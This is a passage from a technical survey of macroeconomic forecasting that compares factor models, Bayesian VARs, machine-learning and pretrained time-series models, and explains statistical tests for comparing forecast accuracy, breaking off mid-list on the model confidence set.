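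Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio (2022), in *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model*, allow an index model to change in two ways. The responses to the indexes can drift while the index weights stay fixed. The error covariance matrix can also move, which econometricians call stochastic volatility:

$$H_t=\kappa H_{t-1}+(1-\kappa)\hat\varepsilon_t\hat\varepsilon_t'.$$

With $\kappa=0.96$, the latest quarter gets a weight of 4 percent, and the influence of a shock halves in about 17 quarters. Stochastic volatility can improve both the forecast and the estimate of its uncertainty, because the model gives less weight to quarters with large errors when it estimates the index weights.

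The forecasts cover 1973 to early 2020 and use 25 quarterly US series. The benchmark was a VAR with all 25 variables, coefficients that change over time, and stochastic volatility. The ratios below appear to be ratios of mean squared errors, since their square roots are close to the published ratios of absolute errors.

| Model | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 4 quarters | Consumer prices, 1 quarter | Consumer prices, 4 quarters |
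|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index model, nothing changes | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Index model, changing variances | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Index model, changing variances and responses | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Factor model | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| FAVAR, changing variances and coefficients | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The improvement is large only for inflation one quarter ahead, and most of it comes from letting the variances change over time. Letting the responses change as well makes little difference to these forecasts, although it improves density forecasts of GDP. Letting only the responses change raises the error for GDP one quarter ahead to 0.73.

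The benchmark is weak, however. For GDP one quarter ahead, a random walk has an MSE 0.82 times the benchmark's, so the best index model reduces MSE by 41 percent relative to the benchmark but by only 28 percent relative to the random walk. The comparison also doesn't include a small VAR.

Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues instead reduce the number of ways in which a small VAR can change. A system with four variables and five lags has 94 changing parameters, counting the error variances and covariances. The standard approach gives each its own random walk. Their model stacks the parameters in a vector $\theta_t$ and lets a few factors drive them:

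$$\theta_t=\theta_0+\Lambda f_t+\omega_t.$$

In forecasts for 1980 to 2013 with five lags, one factor version had a lower RMSE for inflation than the standard benchmark, by 9 percent one quarter ahead and 25 percent eight quarters ahead. With two lags, the gain was at most 2 percent. The five-lag benchmark was less accurate than the two-lag one, so part of the improvement comes from offsetting the harm done by too many lags. Compared with the two-lag benchmark, the five-lag factor version still had an RMSE for inflation roughly 7 to 18 percent lower from three quarters ahead onwards. It brought no consistent gain for GDP, and its interest rate forecasts were mostly worse.

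### What to do about 2020

The spring of 2020 causes a different problem, because a few months can outweigh decades of data. Suppose a monthly series has variance one and a coefficient of 0.5 on the previous month's value over 720 ordinary months. The least-squares estimate of that coefficient is the sum of products of neighbouring months, about 360, divided by the sum of squares, about 720. A fall of 40 standard deviations, followed by a rise of 10 and a return to normal, adds −400 to the first sum and 1,700 to the second, so the estimate drops from 0.50 to −0.02.

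The same months inflate the estimated error variance, which makes forecast intervals too wide. They can also dominate the first principal component, which then mostly reflects the lockdown. Deleting or capping extreme values reduces this distortion of the factors but does not measure how uncertain the following months are.

Lenza and Primiceri, in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the observations but multiply the errors by a scale $s_t$:

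$$z_t=c+A_1z_{t-1}+\dots+A_pz_{t-p}+s_tu_t.$$

The scale $s_t$ is one before March 2020. The model estimates separate values for March, April and May, after which the scale decays towards one at an estimated rate. Dividing each month's equation by $s_t$ restores a constant error variance and gives the extreme months little weight. In the example, the scale is 30 in the month of the rebound and the month after it. This divides both months' contributions to the two sums by 900, and the estimated coefficient returns to about 0.50. Lenza and Primiceri conclude that dropping the pandemic months may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but greatly understates the uncertainty of forecasts.

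Their scale applies equally to every variable and requires the forecaster to know when the extreme period began. Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens relax both restrictions in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*. Ordinary stochastic volatility treats a jump as the start of a lasting turbulent period, so forecast intervals stay wide long after the shock. They add a temporary component that lets any variable have an occasional outlier in a single month. The model estimates from the data whether a large error reflects lasting turbulence or a brief disruption. This made density forecasts much less sensitive to the pandemic observations, and in historical tests the model forecast at least as well as one with ordinary stochastic volatility.

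## How do these models do in current tests, including against machine learning?

In the two largest tests published in 2026, both by Carriero and colleagues, factor models and large Bayesian VARs beat an AR(1) only slightly for the typical US series one month ahead, and not at all a year ahead. The best machine-learning forecasters do a little better. Neither test uses a small VAR as the benchmark, and a well-chosen one may be harder to beat than an AR(1), which uses only one lag of a series' own past.

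### 120 series from 1985 to 2019

In the language-model study, the factor forecast adds the first principal component of the panel to a series' own lags. The Bayesian VAR contains all 120 series, with six lags and a Minnesota prior. Carriero and colleagues also estimated two machine-learning methods on the same data. One is a neural network that predicts each series only from its own last twelve months. The other, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), uses the whole panel. A regression tree sorts past months into groups with yes-or-no rules, such as whether unemployment is above 6 percent, and gives every month in a group the same forecast. BART adds up many small trees, 250 in this study.

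The last four rows of the table are pretrained models, neural networks that their developers trained on large collections of other series. The table gives each model's median, lowest and highest relative RMSE across the 120 series.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Range, 1 month | Range, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.77–1.10 | 0.63–1.13 |
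| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.83–1.16 | 0.67–1.16 |
| Neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.73–1.91 | 0.61–1.42 |
| BART | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.011 | 1.023 | 0.86–1.42 | 0.67–1.91 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 0.71–1.48 | 0.48–1.44 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 0.70–1.44 | 0.62–1.32 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.72–1.09 | 0.58–1.08 |
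| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.58–1.10 |

The factor model's 0.965 corresponds to a relative MSE of 0.93, a gain of 7 percent. Stock and Watson reported a much larger gain, 43 percent, for forecasts of industrial production a year ahead, but the two tests differ in important ways.

One difference is that the target here is growth in the single month twelve months ahead, rather than average growth over the year. Suppose monthly growth is the sum of a persistent part, with variance 1 and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.9, and unpredictable noise with variance 3. A forecaster who observes the persistent part exactly can explain 31 percent of the variance of average growth over the next year, but only 2 percent of the variance in the twelfth month. For growth rates like this one, almost any method will have a ratio close to one at twelve months.

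The factor model also has only one factor, whereas most of Stock and Watson's gain in forecasting real activity came from the second factor. The result is therefore a weak test of how well factor models can forecast output and employment.

The medians over 120 series also hide large gains for some labour-market series. The factor model's relative RMSE for payroll employment three months ahead is 0.75, so its MSE is 44 percent lower than the AR(1)'s. Its relative RMSE for the unemployment rate a year ahead is 0.85. The Bayesian VAR's relative RMSE for weekly hours in goods-producing industries is 0.73 at both six and twelve months.

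### How much of the gain comes from other series?

Some of these gains probably come from using more of a series' own past, as in Koop and colleagues' test of random compression. The neural network uses no other series, yet its median ratio for the 31 labour-market series one month ahead is 0.905, compared with 0.930 for the factor model and 0.954 for the Bayesian VAR. The network has twelve lags but is also nonlinear, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lags. It does show that beating an AR(1) is not evidence that the rest of the panel helped. At three months the factor model is ahead, with 0.874 against the network's 0.899.

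The benchmark is probably weak for prices too. The study forecasts the level of inflation rather than its change. A year ahead, an AR(1) forecast of monthly inflation is close to the average of the estimation sample, which includes the high inflation of the 1970s. Inflation after 1985 was mostly lower, so any method that follows its recent level should beat the AR(1). For consumption prices a year ahead, the relative RMSE is 0.91 for the factor model and 0.82 for Moirai, but the Bayesian VAR, at 1.02, does not improve on the AR(1).

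The nonlinear methods forecast persistent series poorly. For interest and exchange rates, the neural network and BART have median ratios between 1.09 and 1.23 at the four horizons in the table, while the linear models stay between 0.96 and 1.02. No method clearly beat the AR(1) from 2020 to 2022, even when the forecasts made between March and June 2020 are excluded.

### Models trained on other people's data

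Every method described so far estimates its coefficients from the panel it forecasts. The developers of a pretrained forecasting model instead train one large network on series from many fields, such as electricity demand, web traffic and retail sales. A forecaster can then give the network the history of a new series and get a forecast without estimating anything, which machine-learning researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Google's TimesFM has about 200 million parameters and was trained on roughly 100 billion observations.

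Most of these models use the transformer architecture, which also underlies language models. Its main component is attention, which Chen and Wang describe as combining past observations using weights that depend on the observed history. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5 always carries half of one month's deviation into the next, whereas an attention model can carry over most of a fall that continues a long decline and almost none of a one-month spike.

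The original Chronos, from Amazon, rescales a series, divides its range into bins, and predicts the next bin the way a language model predicts the next word. Chronos-2 works with short segments of the series instead of bins, and can use several related series at once.

Of the six families of pretrained models in the study, only Chronos, TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai were competitive with the AR(1). The others sometimes produced absurd forecasts; for one series, Lag-Llama's one-month RMSE was 7.3 times the AR(1)'s. The newer Chronos-2 has the lowest median MSE in the table at every horizon, about 11 percent below the AR(1)'s at one month and 4 percent below at twelve.

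Carriero and colleagues also built a hybrid that fits the Bayesian VAR, collects its past residuals, and uses a pretrained model to forecast the next ones. If the VAR predicts growth of 2.0 percent and the pretrained model predicts a residual of −0.3, the hybrid forecast is 1.7 percent. The hybrid mainly reduces the worst failures. One month ahead, the highest ratio for any series falls from 1.48 to 1.15 for TimesFM and from 1.44 to 1.14 for Moirai. The median improves modestly. At three months it is 0.956 with TimesFM and 0.960 with Moirai, compared with 0.970 for the VAR alone, and at twelve months the gain is negligible. Chronos-2 on its own has a lower median than either hybrid at all four horizons.

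They attribute the hybrid's success to the VAR and the pretrained models doing well on different series. The correlation across series between the relative RMSEs of the VAR and TimesFM is only 0.07 one month ahead, rising to 0.59 at six months. This is suggestive, but the gain from combining two forecasts depends on whether their errors coincide month by month, and two models can do well on different series and still miss the same turning points. Adding TimesFM also lowers the VAR's median relative RMSE by less at one month (0.003) than at three (0.014), whereas their explanation predicts a larger gain at one month, where the correlation is lower.

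### What the models may already have seen

A pretrained model released in 2024 may have been trained on data from the 2008 recession, so a test of how well it forecasts 2008 may be contaminated, a problem machine-learning researchers call data leakage. The training collections of Moirai, Lag-Llama and Tiny Time Mixers include a large part of FRED-MD, so these models may have been trained on the outcomes they are tested on. Even a model that was not trained on the target series could have learned what happened in those years from other series.

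For housing starts twelve months ahead, TimesFM's relative RMSE is 0.48, which corresponds to an MSE 77 percent lower than the AR(1)'s. Its error was this low because it predicted the collapse of 2007–2009 almost perfectly. The Bayesian VAR picked up the slump only with a delay and had a ratio of 0.86. However, TimesFM's training data cover those years, so it is impossible to tell how much of its accuracy reflects forecasting ability.

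Retraining such a large model at every forecast date would be extremely expensive. Carriero and colleagues instead gave the econometric models the same kind of advantage by estimating the factor model and the Bayesian VAR on data up to December 2022 and then "forecasting" 1985 to 2019. Both improved greatly, beating the AR(1) for most series and doing much better than Moirai and TimesFM.

This shows that hindsight can matter more than the choice of method, but it is less useful for estimating how much hindsight helped the pretrained models. An equation with 721 coefficients can closely fit the months used to estimate it, even with shrinkage, whereas FRED-MD is a tiny part of a pretrained model's training data. When Carriero and colleagues trained TimesFM and Moirai further on FRED-MD, adjusting only part of each network to avoid overfitting, the models' forecasts barely improved.

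Data revisions cause a second form of leakage. Removing the later years from the training data would not prevent it, because today's figures for the earlier years include revisions made since then.

### A real-time test

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST, a small network with about one million parameters, to avoid both problems. They train it in two stages. In the first, it learns to forecast about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden breaks and spikes. This stage uses no economic data and takes about a day on one graphics processor.

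MACROCAST's second training stage restarts from the first-stage model for every monthly vintage of FRED-MD. Carriero and colleagues estimate factor models, Bayesian VARs and autoregressions on that vintage alone and use them to simulate economies. They add panels made by reshuffling blocks of the actual data, for a total of 2,100 panels, each 400 months long. Training on these panels takes nine minutes. MACROCAST's economic training data therefore comes largely from simulations of the models it is then tested against.

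The real-time test covers 123 series and forecasts made from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding forecasts for the first half of 2020. Each forecast is measured against the figure published about six months after the target month. The Bai–Ng criterion sets the number of factors in the factor model, up to a maximum of eight. The table gives the median relative RMSE.

| Method | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
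|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The factor model lowers the typical RMSE by about 2 percent one month ahead but gives no improvement from three months on. The Bayesian VAR does slightly worse. MACROCAST has the lowest median RMSE ratio from one month on, tying with Chronos-2 at six months. However, a ratio of 0.971 is only a 6 percent reduction in MSE, and by twelve months the reduction is 1 percent.

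MACROCAST's advantage lies more in consistency. It beats the AR(1) for 86 percent of the series one month ahead and about 75 percent a year ahead, while the Bayesian VAR's share falls from 53 to 17 percent. With the econometric models, about a quarter of the series have a ratio above 1.10 a year ahead. Training on simulations from several models may work somewhat like averaging their forecasts, which also tends to avoid large failures. The test does not include such an average, so it cannot show whether the network improves on one.

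The current-month column is the closest match to the one-month column in the earlier table from the language-model study. A forecaster in March has data up to February at best, so a forecast for March is already one month beyond the data, and the "one month ahead" forecast for April is two months beyond. Comparing these two columns, Chronos-2 does almost as well in real time, with 0.952 against 0.945, while the factor model worsens from 0.965 to 0.977 and the Bayesian VAR from 0.983 to 1.007. The periods and some transformations also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of real-time data.

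The choice of transformation affects the results for prices. The standard FRED-MD transformations use changes in inflation, so the AR(1) no longer pulls its forecasts towards the average inflation of past decades. With these transformations, all five methods have median ratios for prices between 0.99 and 1.01 a year ahead.

As before, the results for individual series are much more varied than the medians.

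| Target | Months ahead | Factor model | Bayesian VAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| | 6 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.849 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| | 6 | 0.994 | 1.002 | 1.007 | 0.992 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| | 6 | 1.018 | 1.054 | 1.015 | 0.992 |
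| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.576 | 1.557 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| | 6 | 1.040 | 1.098 | 0.939 | 0.952 |

The Bayesian VAR's MSE for unemployment one month ahead is 34 percent below the AR(1)'s, as good as Chronos-2's and far better than MACROCAST's, but its MSE for the federal funds rate is more than twice the AR(1)'s. In the earlier language-model study, the same type of model had a relative RMSE of 0.85 for the funds rate one month ahead. Carriero and colleagues attribute the difference to that study using the level of the rate, while this one uses its monthly change. Koop and colleagues' Bayesian VAR had a similar problem with the funds rate after 1987, so forecasters should be careful about including interest rates in a large system without checking how the model handles them.

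The large pretrained models again do best on housing. Chronos-2's median ratio for housing series a year ahead is 0.762, compared with 0.921 for MACROCAST and above one for both econometric models. Hindsight or Chronos-2's much greater size could explain part of the gap between Chronos-2 and MACROCAST.

MACROCAST's gains also vary by period, and are largest around the 2001 recession and especially the 2008–2009 crisis. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. MACROCAST forecast the federal funds rate much less accurately than the AR(1) when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily in 2022 and 2023. Even this test involves some hindsight, because the choices of transformations and excluded series rely on later data, and a forecaster in 1999 would not have had this type of network.

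### Pretrained models against small and large VARs

Guerron-Quintana and co-authors (2026) include the smaller systems that both of these studies leave out. According to Carriero and colleagues' summary of the paper, it compares Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD variables. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises, when structural breaks make linear models unreliable. Training it further on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse.

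Knowing the outcome would also help most in crises, and the test does not rule out leakage. Leakage is less likely to be the whole explanation, because MACROCAST also does best around recessions even though it had no access to later data. But Chronos-2's win over VARs of every size is little help in deciding whether a forecaster with a conventional VAR should add variables. Koop's 2011 comparison, in which a well-shrunk three-variable VAR roughly matched the larger ones a year ahead, is more informative on that question.

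### Which features of machine learning help?

A machine-learning method usually differs from a factor model in several ways at once, so comparing their forecasts does not show which difference caused a gain. Goulet Coulombe and co-authors (2022) varied these features separately in *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*. They found that nonlinearity was the main source of improvement, and that the gains were largest in times of high uncertainty, financial stress and collapsing house prices. The standard factor model remained the best way to condense many predictors. They also recommend choosing a model's settings by cross-validation and keeping the usual squared-error criterion for estimation.

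In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros and co-authors (2021) also found that machine-learning models with many predictors consistently beat their benchmarks for US inflation. The best was the random forest, which averages many regression trees grown on resampled data. They credit its performance to the way it selects variables and its ability to capture nonlinear relationships.

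These findings seem to conflict with BART's poor results in the language-model study. BART may do poorly there because it has to find nonlinear patterns in more than a hundred separate series, one target at a time, with only a few hundred months of data. Having so many predictors and so few observations also ruins an unrestricted linear regression, and the problem is worse when the shape of each relationship is unknown.

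Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, reduce the problem by having the variables share their nonlinear patterns. Their model is

$$y_t = A x_t + \Lambda\,\mu(x_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ contains the lagged values of all the variables and $A x_t$ is an ordinary linear VAR. The list $\mu(x_t)$ contains a few nonlinear functions, each a sum of 250 small trees, and $\Lambda$ contains each variable's response to them. For instance, one function might stay near zero while credit conditions are normal and drop sharply once they tighten beyond some point. Output, investment and housing could all respond to that function by different amounts, so the data on all three would help to estimate its shape.

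The test used 22 quarterly US series, with forecasts from 2002 to 2023. The benchmark was the same VAR without the nonlinear functions. The energy score measures the accuracy of the density forecasts for all the variables jointly. It is lower, and therefore better, when a forecast places its probability close to the outcome without spreading it too widely. The ratios below are not comparable with relative RMSEs.

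| Model | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared nonlinear function | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Eight shared functions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| A separate function for each variable | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Linear VAR with drifting coefficients | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 0.99 |

The gain is negligible one quarter ahead and around 10 percent beyond that. A single shared function achieves nearly all of this gain, which supports the idea that the variables depart from linearity in similar ways. Estimation takes about nine minutes with eight shared functions, compared with half an hour with separate functions. In simulations where the true relationships were linear, the extra flexibility did almost no harm.

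The one-quarter-ahead result reversed after 2019, which the average does not show. With eight functions, the ratio was 0.87 in 2002–2007 and 0.96 in 2008–2019, but 1.06 in 2020–2023. Four quarters ahead, it was below one in all three periods.

It is not entirely clear why the model forecasts better. The estimated nonlinear part is small and matters mainly around recessions. Its standard deviation is less than a tenth of the linear part's for GDP, unemployment and the federal funds rate. Yet the funds rate, which hardly responds to the nonlinear functions, shows the largest gains, more than 30 percent on a similar score in 2008–2019. Perhaps the trees absorb unusual quarters that would otherwise distort the linear coefficients. The benchmark also assumes a constant error variance, so part of the gain could come from a better description of uncertainty rather than better central forecasts.

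### When volatility affects the forecast

Stochastic volatility usually affects a forecast's central value only indirectly, through the estimated coefficients. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, let it do so directly. For series $i$, their equation is

$$y_{it} = \text{lags of all series} + b_i'f_t + \beta_i s_{it} + s_{it}\varepsilon_{it}.$$

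The three factors in $f_t$ move many series at once, and each has its own changing volatility. The standard deviation of series $i$'s own shock is $s_{it}$, and $\beta_i$ measures its effect on the series' expected value. With 20 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2024, the estimate of $\beta_i$ for GDP growth is −0.19. If $s_{it}$ rises from 0.5 to 1 standard deviations of GDP growth, expected growth falls by about 0.09 standard deviations. The estimates of $\beta_i$ are also clearly negative for six other measures of real activity, including industrial production and employment.

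The gains from adding factors to a VAR depend on the variable and the period. The benchmark has the same 20 variables and stochastic volatility but no factors. When the 2008 crisis began, most of the factor versions had larger one-quarter-ahead errors than the benchmark. Within a few quarters they became more accurate for prices, interest rates and interest rate spreads. In 2020 and 2021 they were again generally more accurate for these variables one quarter ahead, but four quarters ahead they were less accurate for both measures of producer prices.

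Hiraki and colleagues concentrate on eight series, which do not include GDP or unemployment. They chose three of the eight, the spreads, partly because the gains there were notable. Before the pandemic, letting volatility affect the expected values improved forecasts only modestly, so most of the factor versions' advantage in that period must have come from the factors.

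## How can one tell whether a measured gain is real?

Many of the gains in the 2026 tests are a few percent of the MSE, and a gap that small can easily arise by chance. Larger gaps are uncertain too. Stock and Watson's relative MSE of 0.57 for industrial production had a standard error of 0.27. Most studies now judge such gaps with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

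### The Diebold–Mariano test

For each forecast date $t$, subtract the large model's squared error from the small model's:

$$d_t=e_{1,t}^2-e_{2,t}^2.$$

A positive $d_t$ means that the large model came closer to the outcome. The null hypothesis is that these differences average zero in the long run. With $P$ forecasts made $h$ periods ahead, the statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/P}},$$

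where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart. Without the sum, this would be an ordinary t-statistic. The sum allows for overlap, because forecasts made in neighbouring periods miss many of the same surprises when $h$ is greater than one.

Suppose two models each make ten forecasts two quarters ahead, and the differences are 3, 4, 1, −1, 0, 2, 3, 1, −2 and −1. Their average is 1 and their variance is 3.6, so ignoring the overlap gives a statistic of $1/\sqrt{3.6/10}=1.67$. The covariance between neighbouring differences is 1.5. Including it raises the variance term to $3.6+2\times1.5=6.6$ and lowers the statistic to 1.23.

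Ten forecasts are too few for the normal approximation. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold therefore multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}},$$

which is 0.85 here, and compare the result with a t-distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. The final value is 1.04, far below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies the same correction to forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation.

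At long horizons, the estimated variance becomes unreliable. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the estimate is often negative in samples of realistic size, which leaves the statistic undefined. Giving distant covariances less weight guarantees a positive value but can understate the variance. Halving the weight on the covariance in the example would raise the uncorrected statistic from 1.23 to 1.40.

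Small gains take a long time to establish. If two models' errors are normal, independent over time and have a correlation of 0.95, the differences between their squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.62 times the error variance. A 5 percent reduction in MSE then needs about 620 monthly forecasts, or 52 years, to be two standard errors from zero.

### When the large model contains the small one

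An AR is a diffusion index forecast with the coefficients on the factors set to zero, so econometricians call it nested in the larger model. If those coefficients really are zero and the forecaster knows all the others, the two models make identical errors. Every $d_t$ is then zero, and the theory behind the test does not apply because the differences have no variance.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the extra coefficients, which adds noise to the large model's forecasts. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two forecasts. Since $e_2=e_1+(f_1-f_2)$,

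$$e_1^2-e_2^2=-2e_1(f_1-f_2)-(f_1-f_2)^2.$$

If the small model is correct, its error is unrelated to anything known when the forecast is made, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The last term is always negative. The small model should therefore have the lower MSE under the null hypothesis that the extra coefficients are zero.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this bias by adding the squared gap between the forecasts back:

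$$c_t=e_{1,t}^2-\left[e_{2,t}^2-(f_{1,t}-f_{2,t})^2\right].$$

The forecaster regresses $c_t$ on a constant and rejects the small model if the t-statistic exceeds 1.282 for a 10 percent test or 1.645 for a 5 percent test. The test is one-sided because extra series with real information can only raise the average of $c_t$.

In 48 sets of simulations in which the small model was correct, a nominal 10 percent test should have rejected it 10 percent of the time. The median rejection rate was 0.8 percent without the adjustment and 8 percent with it. The adjustment also helps the test detect useful series. Clark and West simulated GDP growth that did depend on a factor index, with 80 quarters in a rolling estimation window and 40 forecasts. The adjusted test rejected the small model 96 percent of the time, and the unadjusted test rejected it 54 percent of the time.

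The adjusted test is less reliable for year-ahead monthly forecasts, where it wrongly rejected the small model up to 19 percent of the time. A bootstrap kept the rate close to 10 percent. It simulates many datasets in which the small model is true and repeats the whole comparison on each to see how large the statistic becomes by chance. Clark and West's bootstrap used the correct form of the process that generated the simulated data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on real data.

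Many comparisons fall between the nested and non-nested cases. For example, a FAVAR and a small VAR with one additional variable overlap, because both reduce to the same model if neither the factors nor the variable matters. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle this by adding a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so the forecaster doesn't first have to determine which case applies.

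### Useful information or a better forecast?

Clark and West's application shows why a significant result can be misleading. They forecast quarterly US GDP growth from 1985 to 2004 with an AR(1), then added four lags of the Chicago Fed's factor index of economic activity. With a rolling window of 67 quarters, the MSE was 3.89 for the AR(1) and 3.93 with the index. The unadjusted t-statistic was −0.09 and the adjusted one was 2.07. The index very likely contained information about future growth, but using it would not have improved on the AR(1) forecasts.

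Clark and West test whether the extra series would improve the forecast if the forecaster knew the coefficients. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003, published in a journal in 2006), Giacomini and White instead test the whole forecasting method, including the estimation procedure and window length. Their test therefore counts estimation noise against the large model, which is appropriate for someone choosing between forecasts. By the earlier rule, an extra series with a nonzero coefficient makes the forecast neither better nor worse if the squared coefficient times the series' independent variance is about $s^2/T$.

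To compare average accuracy, Giacomini and White use essentially the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Their theory requires a rolling window of limited length, because with an expanding window the estimation noise would eventually disappear. Even then the theory can fail, as McCracken (2020) shows in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* with a counterexample in which the statistic grows without limit although the null hypothesis is true.

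They also test whether a forecaster could predict which method will do better next, by checking whether the difference $d_{t+h}$ is related to something known at date $t$, such as the latest observed difference. In their application to 146 US series, with forecasts from 1972 to 1998, diffusion indexes beat an AR in 7 of 12 comparisons for real activity, and Bayesian shrinkage did so in 11. For prices, both were mostly indistinguishable from the AR. A procedure that eliminated insignificant predictors one by one, sometimes keeping 40 or more, did worst and often lost even to a random walk.

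Failing to reject the null hypothesis in this conditional test is only weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that with 175 or fewer forecasts the test usually rejected false null hypotheses less than a quarter of the time.

### A small VAR that is too easy to beat

None of these tests can detect a badly specified benchmark. A three-variable VAR with 12 lags has 36 slope coefficients in each equation. With 120 usable months, the formula $K/(T-K-1)$ implies that estimation noise adds 43 percent to the error variance, compared with 5 percent for two lags. A large model with no additional information and 5 percent estimation noise would therefore have an MSE 27 percent below that of the 12-lag VAR. With enough forecasts, this gain would be statistically significant even though the extra series contributed nothing to it.

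The same problem inflates the gains over the 13-lag VAR in Bańbura and colleagues' main comparison. Before crediting the larger dataset, a forecaster should re-estimate the small VAR with lags chosen by BIC and, separately, with mild shrinkage, such as a loose Minnesota prior. Too few lags are also a problem. Clark and West note that their test can reject too often when automatic lag selection leaves the small model seriously misspecified.

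*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* uses a tougher benchmark: at each horizon, either a univariate model or a VAR, whichever has the lower RMSE. This gives the traditional models the benefit of hindsight, so beating them is stronger evidence for a machine-learning model.

### One recession can supply the whole gain

Suppose a large model makes 240 one-month-ahead forecasts. In the twelve months of a recession $d_t$ is 10, and in each of the other 228 months it is −0.2. The average is 0.31, in favour of the large model, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is about 2.2. Yet the large model did worse in 95 percent of the months, and the significant result comes from one recession. The formula for one-month-ahead forecasts has no covariance terms, so it treats the twelve recession months as independent evidence.

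A plot of the running total of $d_t$ shows this clearly. The line would slope gently downwards, jump by 120 during the recession, and then decline again. A steady upward slope would be much better evidence of a lasting advantage. The forecaster can also recompute the MSE ratio without the largest episode, provided they report both results.

*Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, by Giacomini and Rossi, turns the plot into a formal test. Their fluctuation test calculates

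$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t}d_j$$

for every run of $m$ consecutive forecasts, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance term from the Diebold–Mariano statistic. If the largest absolute value exceeds a critical value, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate throughout. Because the forecaster looks at many overlapping windows, the critical value is higher than usual. When each window covers 30 percent of the forecasts, it is about 3 for a 5 percent test, instead of 1.96.

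This test is most useful when the advantage changes sign, as it did around 1985 for D'Agostino and colleagues' factor forecasts of production. Such gains and losses can cancel in a full-sample average, and *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) points out that the ordinary test may then have no power. If one model is consistently better, the ordinary test is more powerful. A short window can isolate a brief episode but makes the test less reliable.

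A significant fluctuation test doesn't show why the advantage changed. Rossi (2022) stresses in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, the target may have become less predictable.

### The best of many models

If a researcher tries 20 models that are all as good as the benchmark, and their test results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to beat it at the 5 percent level. Real models make similar errors, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5 percent. Different lag lengths, numbers of factors and transformations all count as separate attempts. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) shows that trying several estimation windows creates the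 same problem, and proposes tests that cover a range of windows.

*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes White's "reality check", later refined by Hansen, which tests whether any model in a group beats the benchmark. The researcher resamples all the models' loss differences together to estimate how large the best result would be by luck alone.

Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set doesn't need a benchmark. It works as follows:

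1. Start with every model tried, including the unsuccessful ones.
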